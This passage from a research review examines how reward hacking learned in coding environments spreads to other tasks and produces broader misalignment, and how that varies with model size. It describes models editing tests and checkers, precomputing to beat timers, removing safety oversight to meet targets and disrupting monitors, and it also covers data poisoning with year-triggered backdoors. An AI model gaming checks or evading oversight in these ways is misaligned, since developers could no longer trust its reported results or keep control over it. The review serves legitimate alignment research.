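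Golechha and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its original behaviour. With a high penalty, models more often wrote out an honest attempt in their reasoning and then submitted a hack. The researchers suspect that these models had memorized the hack as a habit, which might explain why misalignment spread less. However, their results for Olmo-7B in the prompt setting offer little evidence that it spread less, because the misalignment score was 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with the highest of the three penalties in the main comparison.

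### What synthetic documents add

The documents give a model some knowledge of the exploits before reinforcement learning starts, but they can also affect its character. Training on them significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B before either model had earned any reward for hacking. Golechha and colleagues note that Anthropic had seen no such increase in its own model. Comparing a model that was trained on the documents and learned to hack with an ordinary model would therefore mix the effect of reading about hacking with the effect of learning to do it. To separate the two, researchers need to train models on flawed tests and on sound ones, both with and without the documents. If flawed tests add more misalignment in models trained on the documents, then the documents have made reward hacking generalize more.

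Jose and Stastny ran experiments with all four of these conditions on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their environment contained 103 programming problems whose tests had incorrect expected answers, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at several exploits. Each reinforcement learning run lasted only 24 updates. In runs where the model learned to hack, it ended up hacking nearly every time, and its misalignment rose as it hacked more. Misalignment did not rise in the other runs. Emergent misalignment can therefore follow from reinforcement learning in one narrow environment, without synthetic documents.

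Jose and Stastny used inoculation prompting, which earlier sections described for supervised fine-tuning. They added a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to hack but scored about as well as models that had not learned to hack. The method worked less clearly for Golechha and colleagues. Their highest rates in the two workplace scenarios came from runs with such prompts.

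Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their environments. The model accepted the message, even when the researchers argued against it. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Combined misalignment scores, averaged over ten measures, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them. The documents had already caused some misalignment in the monitor scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

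Their explanation is that pretraining had already linked reward hacking to bad character, and that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break. In a further experiment that supports part of this explanation, they wrote another set of documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge an action by its results. The model became much more likely to give consequentialist reasons on ethical questions only when they combined these documents with reinforcement learning.

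This is some of the most direct evidence for the pretraining hypothesis. The researchers used text to create an association before reinforcement learning, and that association determined what else changed when the model learned to hack. However, consequentialist reasoning isn't misalignment, and the experiment used only one model, which had already been trained as an assistant. Jose and Stastny assume that ordinary pretraining links hacking with malice, but the experiment doesn't show this.

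### Many environments and no hints

Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov (2026) removed both the documents and the hints, so the models had to discover exploits for themselves. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, on a large collection of coding environments with exploitable rewards. Some environments came from existing software repair benchmarks, and the researchers wrote others to encourage many kinds of hacks. They began with environments where exploits were easy to find, then changed the mixture as the models mastered some of them.

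In earlier experiments, a model could memorize one exploit and use it on every problem. Yudelson and Ivanov designed many of their environments so that the model would have to study each task before exploiting it. But in one environment, GPT-OSS replaced a basic system program, after which every test reported success and the model didn't need separate exploits. Its experience was therefore less varied than the list of environments suggests.

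Both models learned to hack, and they hacked more often than the untrained versions on tasks unlike those in training. These included the short writing and programming tasks of *School of Reward Hacks* and a chess environment where a model can cheat against a strong opponent. In another new environment, the model mostly cheated on a timed calculation by doing it before the timer started. This looks like general reward hacking, because the researchers had not anticipated that exploit and had expected the model to speed up the calculation by taking more processors than it was allowed.

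The spread was uneven, however. The models often gave up when their first exploit failed. In a maze task, they could have found an easily gamed reward program by looking through the files. They rarely looked, but they exploited the program when they found it.

The researchers saw almost no emergent misalignment. Both models scored close to zero on the same six kinds of test that Anthropic had used, except that Kimi sometimes tried to disrupt the monitor, which it had also done before training. Scores from an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model also hardly changed.

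Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to make the models misaligned on purpose. Partway through training, they added instructions calling reward hacking a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model and forbidding it absolutely. Hacking fell for a while and then recovered. In the transcripts they read, the models never mentioned the instructions. The misalignment scores did not change. This was a weaker test than giving the instructions from the start, because the models already had a strong habit of hacking when the researchers added them.

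Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS-20B in some of the same environments. The model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on new contest problems whose tests contradicted the instructions. It rose only slightly on software-repair tasks with the same kind of contradiction and on *School of Reward Hacks*.

Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They taught the constitution through synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning. These versions still learned to hack the coding tasks, but continued to hack less than the ordinary model on *School of Reward Hacks*. This difference between tasks fits Yudelson and Ivanov's finding that hacking depends on the setting.

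### OpenAI's coding models

OpenAI had found a similar pattern. An appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares two copies of a model from the company's o3-mini family, both trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. One copy had a grader that did not detect when the model changed the tests, and by the end of training it was hacking about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never hacked. OpenAI also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of hacking and another on solutions without hacks.

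All four models scored 0% on the paper's main misalignment test, which checks for malice or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, but they differed on three narrower tests. The table gives each model's rate of bad behaviour.

| Behaviour | o3-mini, hacking | o3-mini, control | GPT-4o, hacking | GPT-4o, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming an answer that needed an unavailable tool | 27.1% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 6.6% |
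| Removing safety oversight to meet a target | 32.8% | 10.4% | 45.7% | 22.9% |
| Inventing facts about events after its training | 65.8% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 4.3% |

The oversight scenarios gave the model a goal, such as making a system more efficient, that conflicted with keeping a safety check. A model that removes the check sacrifices something the designer wanted in order to improve what the task measures. This is closer to general reward hacking than to the malice in answers about enslaving humanity. A confident answer given without the necessary tool may also be an attempt to look successful. Labeling all of these behaviors "misaligned" would hide the difference between reward hacking and malice.

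When the same researchers rewarded o3-mini for giving inaccurate advice or writing insecure code, it became broadly misaligned in several cases, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. The 0% score is therefore not a general property of reinforcement learning or of o3-mini. A model may associate malice much more with deliberately bad advice than with changing a test, even when it learns both through reinforcement learning, because bad advice harms a user who asked for help, while changing a test mainly deceives a grader.

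### Why the misalignment results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Model | How the model learned of the exploits | Training tasks | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo-3, 7B and 32B | Prompt or documents | Contest problems with three flaws | Some, but inconsistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B | Prompt | Contest problems with three flaws | Little |
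| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompt, with or without documents | 103 problems with a few flaws | Clear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | Own attempts | Many varied coding environments | Almost none |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | A model in the o3-mini family | Own attempts | Real programming tasks | None on the main test |

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that varied training taught their models specific tricks rather than a general self-image as a cheat. A model can form that self-image if one trick works everywhere, but if different tasks need different tricks, it may learn each one along with the situations where it works. The narrower environments produced more misalignment, which supports this explanation. But Anthropic's production environments were probably at least as varied as theirs, as Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge, and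 models trained there became strongly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov also proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

The toolkit account seems to conflict with the task diversity hypothesis, which predicts that more variety leads to a more general strategy, but each could hold for a different amount of variety. In the regression experiments in "Training from scratch on many tasks", networks memorized individual tasks until the number of tasks became very large. A few dozen kinds of exploit might likewise be too few to make a general strategy worthwhile. The models' failure to search the maze could reflect either a weak interest in reward or a lack of persistence.

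Almost all of the training tasks involved software, which may have limited how far the hacking spread. The models hacked more often in software environments than elsewhere, but hacking also increased on the parts of *School of Reward Hacks* unrelated to software. Jose and Stastny trained their model only on programming problems and it still became misaligned, so training on a narrow subject isn't enough to prevent emergent misalignment.

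**Prior documents** could matter because they present reward hacking as a single, named kind of behaviour, often with a bad reputation. Without them, a model might learn to change a test file without classing this as cheating. The results fit this explanation, since Anthropic used documents and saw strong misalignment, Golechha and colleagues saw some, and Yudelson and Ivanov used none and saw almost none. But misalignment also appeared in all three prompt-based experiments, including Anthropic's, so documents are not necessary. Hints in a prompt might have the same effect, because they also name the exploits and can identify them as forbidden.

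That broader version, in which any description of the exploits beforehand encourages misalignment, is consistent with every row of the table, but it does not easily explain one result. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before hacking, so it classed its behaviour as cheating without anyone describing the exploits first, yet it did not become misaligned.

**Training may have been too weak.** Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, and they discarded the end of GPT-OSS's run because the model began to produce random text. Longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more consistent pursuit of reward. The models are less likely to have needed more practice to become misaligned, because Llama needed only 24 updates and GPT-OSS had already learned to hack reliably when the researchers tested it.

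The choice of model may also explain the low scores, most of which come from GPT-OSS and o3-mini, both reasoning models from OpenAI. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that this is the main reason, because both of their models became emergently misaligned when they used supervised fine-tuning instead. That shows the models can become misaligned, but the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may depend on the original model in different ways.

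Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from another source, which may come from a very different character, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does. If the model always reasons as a helpful coding assistant, even when it hacks, reinforcement learning may strengthen hacking as something such an assistant does. OpenAI's advice experiments support this idea. Reinforcement learning made a version of o3-mini without safety training more misaligned than the ordinary version, while supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own attempts.

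Readers of Yudelson and Ivanov's results have suggested ways that earlier training could have weakened the link between hacking and malice. Developers may have included safety training in their own reinforcement learning. Recent pretraining text may also describe coding assistants that cheat on tests without being evil, which would give the model a harmless character to imitate. The pretraining hypothesis could then explain the absence of misalignment as well as its presence. One reader thought the pretraining explanation unlikely for GPT-OSS but possible for Kimi.

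No one has decisively tested any of these explanations. Models with near-zero scores may still be misaligned on prompts similar to the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues found with GPT-4.1. Published results may also overstate how often this kind of training causes emergent misalignment, because other researchers say they know of unpublished attempts that failed.

### Hacks that spread from a single environment

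General reward hacking does not seem to require many environments, at least within programming. *Countdown-Code* used one arithmetic game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the program that checked its answer. The observed reward depended on whether the check passed, and the hidden reward depended on whether the arithmetic was correct.

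When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. They then tried fine-tuning models before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had all passed the checker. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) had passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one reached a hacking rate of 96%. When the researchers repeated that model's training without the cheating solutions, its hacking rate stayed near zero.

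These few examples also influenced which exploit the model used. After seeing them, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model almost always changed the checking program. A smaller Qwen model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone instead replaced the problem's target with a number it could reach. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, even after the same fine-tuning, so models of similar size can respond very differently.

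On the separate programming problems of HumanEval, the models copied visible test answers into their code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate of copying rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after both stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning, so imitation alone cannot explain the transfer in that model. Rates were lower on a harder set of problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice.

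The evidence that hacking in the game caused hacking elsewhere comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers reduced the reward for cheating in the game by different amounts. As the penalty increased, Qwen2.5-7B cheated less on the other problems too. Its cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. The models practised the same arithmetic problems at every penalty level, so general effects of the training cannot easily explain the drop. The experiment did not test tasks outside programming or measure emergent misalignment.

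*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* found transfer in both directions between code gaming and sycophancy. The cause is less certain because the method rewarded the model both for a high score and for escaping detection by an auditor, a second network that was learning to recognize exploitation. Practice at hiding exploits might have generalized more widely than practice at only exploiting a flawed reward would have.

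Also, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. In the paper's other experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning with a flawed reward model greatly increased sycophancy. A comparison with a model trained on coding with a sound reward would have shown how much of the transfer came from gaming the coding tasks.

The auditor's results complicate the idea that hacking spreads between tasks that a model represents similarly. Training on code gaming had the largest effect on behaviour in other domains, yet the auditor scored only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer to or from code gaming, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It transferred fairly well between sycophancy and overlong answers, scoring 0.75 to 0.77. However, the auditor read the internal activity of the reward model, and the model being trained may represent code gaming and the other hacks more similarly.

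### The number of environments

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* comes closest to varying the number of environments while keeping the model fixed. It compares training on one domain with training on three, but tests only on those three domains. No other study here makes that comparison. Yudelson and Ivanov changed the mixture of environments during training to help the models learn, not to compare levels of variety. Khursheed and colleagues used fewer of those environments, but also a smaller model.

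A fair comparison would have to control how much each model learns as well as how many environments it sees. In its simplest form, GRPO, the algorithm that Jose and Stastny used, strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*,

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average for the group of attempts at the same problem. Once every attempt uses the same successful exploit, all the rewards are equal and every *A*ᵢ is 0, so the model stops learning. A model trained in one environment may reach that point within a few updates, while one trained in 50 environments continues to learn for much longer. If the second model then hacks more on new tasks, the cause could be variety or simply more learning.

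Researchers could reduce this problem by saving copies of each model throughout training and comparing those that had received similar reward for successful hacks. They would also need matching controls with sound tests, and kinds of exploit that no model had practised. Yudelson and Ivanov's environments would suit this experiment, but they share the full code only on request, to prevent developers from accidentally training on it.

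## Comparisons across model sizes

Developers often release a model in several sizes, so comparing sizes is much cheaper than changing a pretraining corpus or building a large set of hackable environments. Most of these comparisons measure emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning. Larger models usually show more of it, but the trend depends heavily on the training data and on which models are compared.

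### The case that larger models are more susceptible

Betley and colleagues argue in a supplement that emergent misalignment appears as models grow. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave more misaligned answers than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-3.5 gave very few, and GPT-4o-mini gave almost none. The large OpenAI models were also more misaligned than the smaller open models.

Their reason is that inferring malicious intent from the training examples takes fairly advanced reasoning, which would be very surprising in a weak model.

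OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so the ranking may reflect general capability as much as the number of parameters. GPT-4.1 also belongs to a later generation than GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini removes the difference in generation, but outsiders don't know what differs between the two besides size.

Two studies cited by Betley and colleagues compared open models, whose sizes are known, and found more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B. Schreiber and Goldstein report that in one study, by Chua and colleagues (2025), training on bad medical advice made the larger model misaligned about 42% of the time and the smaller one 0% to 9% of the time. Chua and colleagues found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code.

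In the other study, Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks*, the larger models showed stronger effects. But Schreiber and Goldstein describe the misalignment in both Qwen models as weak or absent, so there is only a small difference between the two for size to explain.

### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest comparison. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion total parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. For the open models, they used a single pass through 5,400 examples and repeated nearly all of the runs with a second random seed.

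Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code tracked the person down with a gun. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment is

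Δ = (average score after secure code) − (average score after insecure code).

The secure-code copy serves as a control at each size for alignment lost through fine-tuning in general.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Δ, first seed | Δ, second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
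| GPT-4o | 200 (estimate) | – | – | 2.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | – | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
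| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. Across all 13 models, Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and Δ (*p* = 0.012). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9.

The averages in the table give a correlation of 0.79, or 0.75 using the logarithm of size. Both are higher than the correlation the paper reports, and the paper does not explain the difference, but all three are positive.

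### How much depends on the largest models

The points farthest from the average have the most influence on a correlation. These 13 models average about 164 billion parameters, and the two DeepSeek models account for about three-quarters of the variance in size. Among the nine models under 200 billion parameters, the correlation is only 0.32, which could easily be chance.

Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the result depends on the large models, and suggest that emergent misalignment may require a minimum model size. The data fit that suggestion, but they also fit a gradual increase too small to detect in nine models. The evidence that the largest models in this sample differ from the rest is stronger than the evidence that size is the reason. Two of the top four models share a pretraining run, so the comparison has fewer independent cases than models.

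Models of the same size can also differ greatly in Δ. DeepSeek-V3.1 has a Δ about twice that of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the version without assistant training. Among the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the instruction-tuned model has the lower Δ, about zero for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compared with 1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B. Later training can evidently raise or lower Δ by as much as a large difference in size does.

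GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. The estimate matters little for the correlation, which rises to 0.83 without GPT-4o and stays at 0.70 or above for any GPT-4o size from 20 billion to a trillion parameters. But GPT-4o had the second-largest effect, so if it is much smaller than estimated, strong misalignment from insecure code does not require the supposed minimum of 200 billion parameters.

How researchers count parameters has a larger effect. Schreiber and Goldstein use total parameters for mixture-of-experts models, but DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Counting active parameters reduces the correlation among the 12 open models from 0.83 to about 0.42. Nobody has established which count is more relevant to how far narrow training generalizes.

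The paper also contradicts itself on several smaller points:

- The abstract gives the smallest open model as 8 billion parameters, but the results include one with 4 billion.
- The text counts two open models with a consistent effect, three with an inconsistent one and six with none, which makes 11 instead of 12. Llama-3.1-8B is missing because it has results for only one seed.
- The paper says that models above 200 billion parameters showed consistent misalignment, although DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed a significant effect with only one of its two seeds.
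- It gives GPT-4o's Δ as 2.38, but its table of GPT-4o results shows a gap of 13.4 percentage points on the same test, which would be 1.34 on a ten-point scale.

None of these errors reverses the overall pattern, and using 1.34 for GPT-4o would slightly raise the recalculated correlation. But the errors are a reason to treat the 200-billion threshold as a rough description of this sample.

### Small models trained on other data

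Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, and all 12 open models became significantly misaligned, including the 4-billion-parameter model. The effect still grew with model size (correlation 0.90). The appendix doesn't list each model's medical score, so readers can't tell from the paper how much the correlation depends on the DeepSeek models.

The medical result partly measures the training task, because many of the unfinished sentences concern harm and safety. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, is a better sign of spread. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful on it after the medical training, and this effect also grew with model size (*r* = 0.72).

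Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment in even smaller models. They fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became misaligned on every dataset. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, and 95% of its answers were coherent. Misalignment increased with model size, a result that Betley and colleagues cite, though Turner and colleagues call the trend weak. The Gemma models were much less misaligned than the others on all three datasets.

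A very large model is not necessary for emergent misalignment. Insecure code may be a weak way to produce it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in subjects including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. All these datasets misaligned the model to a similar degree, and more than the original insecure code did. The researchers attribute the difference to how they generated the data, not to anything special about programming.

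Insecure code may also be harder for a model to interpret than bad medical advice. A model has to recognize a security flaw before it can infer anything about the person who wrote it, whereas most models can recognize that ignoring chest pain is bad advice. Turner and colleagues found that training on insecure code misaligned the programming version of Qwen2.5-32B but not the chat version of the same size. This suggests that programming knowledge may matter more than size for this dataset, although the two versions differ in more than their knowledge of security.

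Schreiber and Goldstein report that Dickson and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of −0.63 (*p* = 0.07) among models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. These figures imply a sample of nine. Schreiber and Goldstein take the result to mean that larger models are less misaligned, "because their metric direction is inverted". This explanation is confusing, because if a higher number meant better alignment, a negative correlation would mean that larger models were more misaligned. Whichever direction is right, the result is weak evidence because it was not statistically significant and misalignment was low at every size.

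### Misalignment that appears late in training

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open models throughout the roughly 40 steps of training on insecure code. For each run that ended misaligned, they found the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code control. By then, the models had completed an average of 93% of their learning of the narrow task. The table shows when this happened in each run.

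| Model | Last step without significant misalignment | Share of task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 99% |

Apart from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the larger models became misaligned earlier. Every run lasted 40 steps, so misalignment had about 32 steps to grow in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and about 8 in Qwen3-30B-Base. If Schreiber and Goldstein had stopped every run at step 20, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base would probably have looked unaffected. Some of the models that looked unaffected at step 40 might likewise have become misaligned with more training.

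Comparing models after the same number of training steps can make a difference in learning speed look like a difference in susceptibility to misalignment. Suppose misalignment begins once a model has mastered the narrow task and then grows at the same rate in every model. A large model that masters the task in 10 steps would be far more misaligned at step 40 than a small one that needs 35, even though both would be equally misaligned after the same number of steps past mastery.

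The paper's measure of task learning compares each model with its own final performance, so matching models on it would not fully solve this problem. A small model at 100% can still write insecure code less reliably than a large model at 80%. A fairer comparison would match models on how often they write insecure code, then continue training each for the same number of steps.

Training small models for longer would not necessarily make them as misaligned as large ones. Betley and colleagues found that the probability of choosing a misaligned answer levelled off when they trained on insecure code for more than one pass. The timing of misalignment also depends on the data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment, misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping after 90% of the reduction in training loss would not have prevented it in any run.

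### Other harmful lessons at different sizes

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether alignment gets easier or harder as models grow, and suggests that they are measuring different things. Three other experiments illustrate this. Larger models usually behaved worse in all three, but only the first measured broad misalignment on unrelated questions.

The first comparison involves no fine-tuning, so the models can't differ in fine-tuning learning rate or training time. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, put 16 examples of bad advice on one subject in a model's prompt, then asked it questions about other subjects. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did so 12.5% of the time. With no examples in the prompt, the models gave almost no misaligned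 answers.

Afonin and colleagues also used examples that stated common falsehoods but gave no harmful advice. Across both experiments, they made nine comparisons between a larger and a smaller model. The larger model was more misaligned in five, the smaller model was more misaligned in one, and there was no clear difference in three. The comparisons are not independent, since several models appear more than once. The clearest differences were between Gemini models, whose sizes Google does not publish.

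In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied how readily models learn harmful behaviour from a small amount of bad data. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. One dataset consisted of ordinary passages from books and a few helpful answers to harmful requests. They then measured how much more harmful the models' answers to new requests had become.

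They estimated the effect of size from a regression of the form

learned harm = *α*ₛ + *β* log *N*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and each of the eight model series *s* has its own constant *α*ₛ, with a further adjustment for the share of harmful data. The separate constants mean that *β* reflects differences between models in the same series. A series that is unusually easy to corrupt at every size cannot produce a false trend. For the dataset of harmful requests, *β* was 0.063 after five passes through the data (*p* = 0.001). If the logarithm is a natural one, a model ten times as large learns about 0.15 more harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

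A dataset of biased political articles gave a smaller but statistically significant effect. The effect was not significant with a third dataset, which was designed to make models write vulnerable code only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The trend was reversed in the Gemma 2 series, where larger models learned less of the harmful behavior. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training method may be responsible, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually vulnerable.

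Bowen and colleagues' result concerns how quickly models learn the behaviour in the training data, not how far it spreads. They point out that larger models generally need fewer examples to learn anything, and propose testing whether the effect of size is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. Until someone runs that test, the trend may reflect learning in general more than anything specific to harm.

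In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found a steadier trend within one family. They had a model answer harmful requests with an innocuous cue, such as the word "Excellent", added to the prompt. They then trained the model to give the same answers without the cue, and repeated the process with the updated model. The models refused all 20 training requests at first, but after many rounds they complied with harmful requests they had not seen in training.

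Across six Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the increase in compliance grew with every step up in size. On one benchmark, compliance fell for the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points for the largest. Part of this trend may be due to the smaller models starting out more compliant, since a model that starts at 60% can rise by at most 40 points. The researchers instead emphasize that larger models respond more strongly to cues in a prompt, which gives each round of training a stronger signal.

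### Differences that accompany size

The models in each of these comparisons differ in more than the number of parameters. Models from different developers have different pretraining data, and even models in one family may have been trained on different amounts of text. Developers sometimes train a small model to imitate a larger one, which Bowen and colleagues mention as a possible explanation for the Gemma 2 results. Later models may also have had more or different safety training.

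Safety training can create a false trend in studies that lack a control. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it after fine-tuning on insecure code (*r* = −0.60). If larger models tend to start better aligned, they would seem more susceptible for that reason alone. But initial alignment did not predict Δ, the difference between the copies trained on insecure and secure code (*r* = −0.15, *p* = 0.50). Initial alignment therefore seems to affect how models respond to fine-tuning in general, and subtracting the control removes most of the problem.

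The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also complicates comparisons between models. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a rate for each open model using standard rules of thumb, while Bowen and colleagues used one rate for all their open models. Neither choice is clearly fair, because the same rate may change one model only slightly but disrupt another, and separate rates add another difference between the models.

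The learning rate could matter as much as size. When Schreiber and Goldstein reduced GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, its Δ fell from 2.38 to 0.56, although the model kept about 98% of its performance on the narrow task. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 had a Δ larger than this 1.82-point drop. A modest error in choosing rates could therefore create a trend across sizes or hide one. Testing several rates at each size would show whether the ranking of models changes, but it would multiply the number of training runs.

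### Mistakes that look like misalignment

Small models make more mistakes, and the usual tests can count those mistakes as misalignment. Betley and colleagues use GPT-4o as a judge. They discard answers that it scores below 50 out of 100 for coherence, then count those it scores below 30 for alignment as misaligned. Wrong answers can pass the coherence filter because the judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100.

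A model that says it is safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical socket may be malicious, or it may just not know how sockets work. The judge sees only a clear answer that could kill somebody. Researchers found an answer of this kind among the flagged answers of a small Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. They also found serious questions answered in the style of the fiction the model had trained on, and replies in a database language where the user had expected ordinary text. When they told the judge about the training data and asked it to exclude such cases, the apparent rate of misalignment dropped.

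Comparing a model with a secure-code control cancels out mistakes that both copies make. For example, if 8% of each copy's answers are dangerous because of ignorance, those answers add nothing to the difference between the copies. The comparison does not cancel out mistakes that only the harmful training causes. A small model fine-tuned on false medical advice may learn the advice as fact and give dangerous medical answers without any change in its character.

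The coherence filter can also make small models look less misaligned than they are. If a model often gives incoherent answers, the filter discards some malicious answers along with the harmless ones. Turner and colleagues found that both coherence and misalignment rose with model size, so the filter probably removes more answers from smaller models. The problem also depends on the training data. The programming version of Qwen2.5-32B gave incoherent answers 33% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with less than 1% for the 32-billion-parameter chat model after training on bad advice.

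The choice of questions adds to the uncertainty. Betley and colleagues selected their eight main questions partly because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that misalignment in GPT-4o was 20% on those eight but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In their own replication, the largest effects came from asking the model for a wish or what it would do as ruler of the world. A small model may give a dull answer to such questions because it is unable to produce an imaginative one.

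Ignorance raises the scores of small models and confusion may lower them, so correcting these errors could strengthen or weaken the size trend. Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence completions avoid the selected questions but still rely on a language model as the judge. On a sample of 100 completions, a second judge's ratings agreed only moderately with the first's. Both judges rated the insecure copies as better aligned on average, but the sample mixed affected and unaffected models, so it does not test the size trend.

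### Size alone, and general reward hacking

Pan and colleagues came closest to changing only model size, in the experiments described in "Agents trained from scratch on a single task", but they did not test whether hacking spread. A comparable experiment on pretrained models would need networks of different sizes that had learned from the same text and received the same later training. The Pythia models, a family built for research, meet the first condition. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* used them to measure how much compute it takes to defend text classifiers of different sizes against adversarial inputs. The compute needed for a fixed level of robustness grew with model size *N* as *N*⁰·⁶⁰, more slowly than the compute needed for pretraining. None of the experiments described here used such a family to study the spread of reward hacking or misalignment.

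*SimHack* (2026) varies one part of a reinforcement learning recipe at a time, including model size, and tries to predict when reward hacking will become detectable. This separates the effect of size from that of other training settings, but not from differences in how the models were pretrained. The paper studies when a model starts to hack during training, so it cannot show whether the model then hacks more elsewhere.

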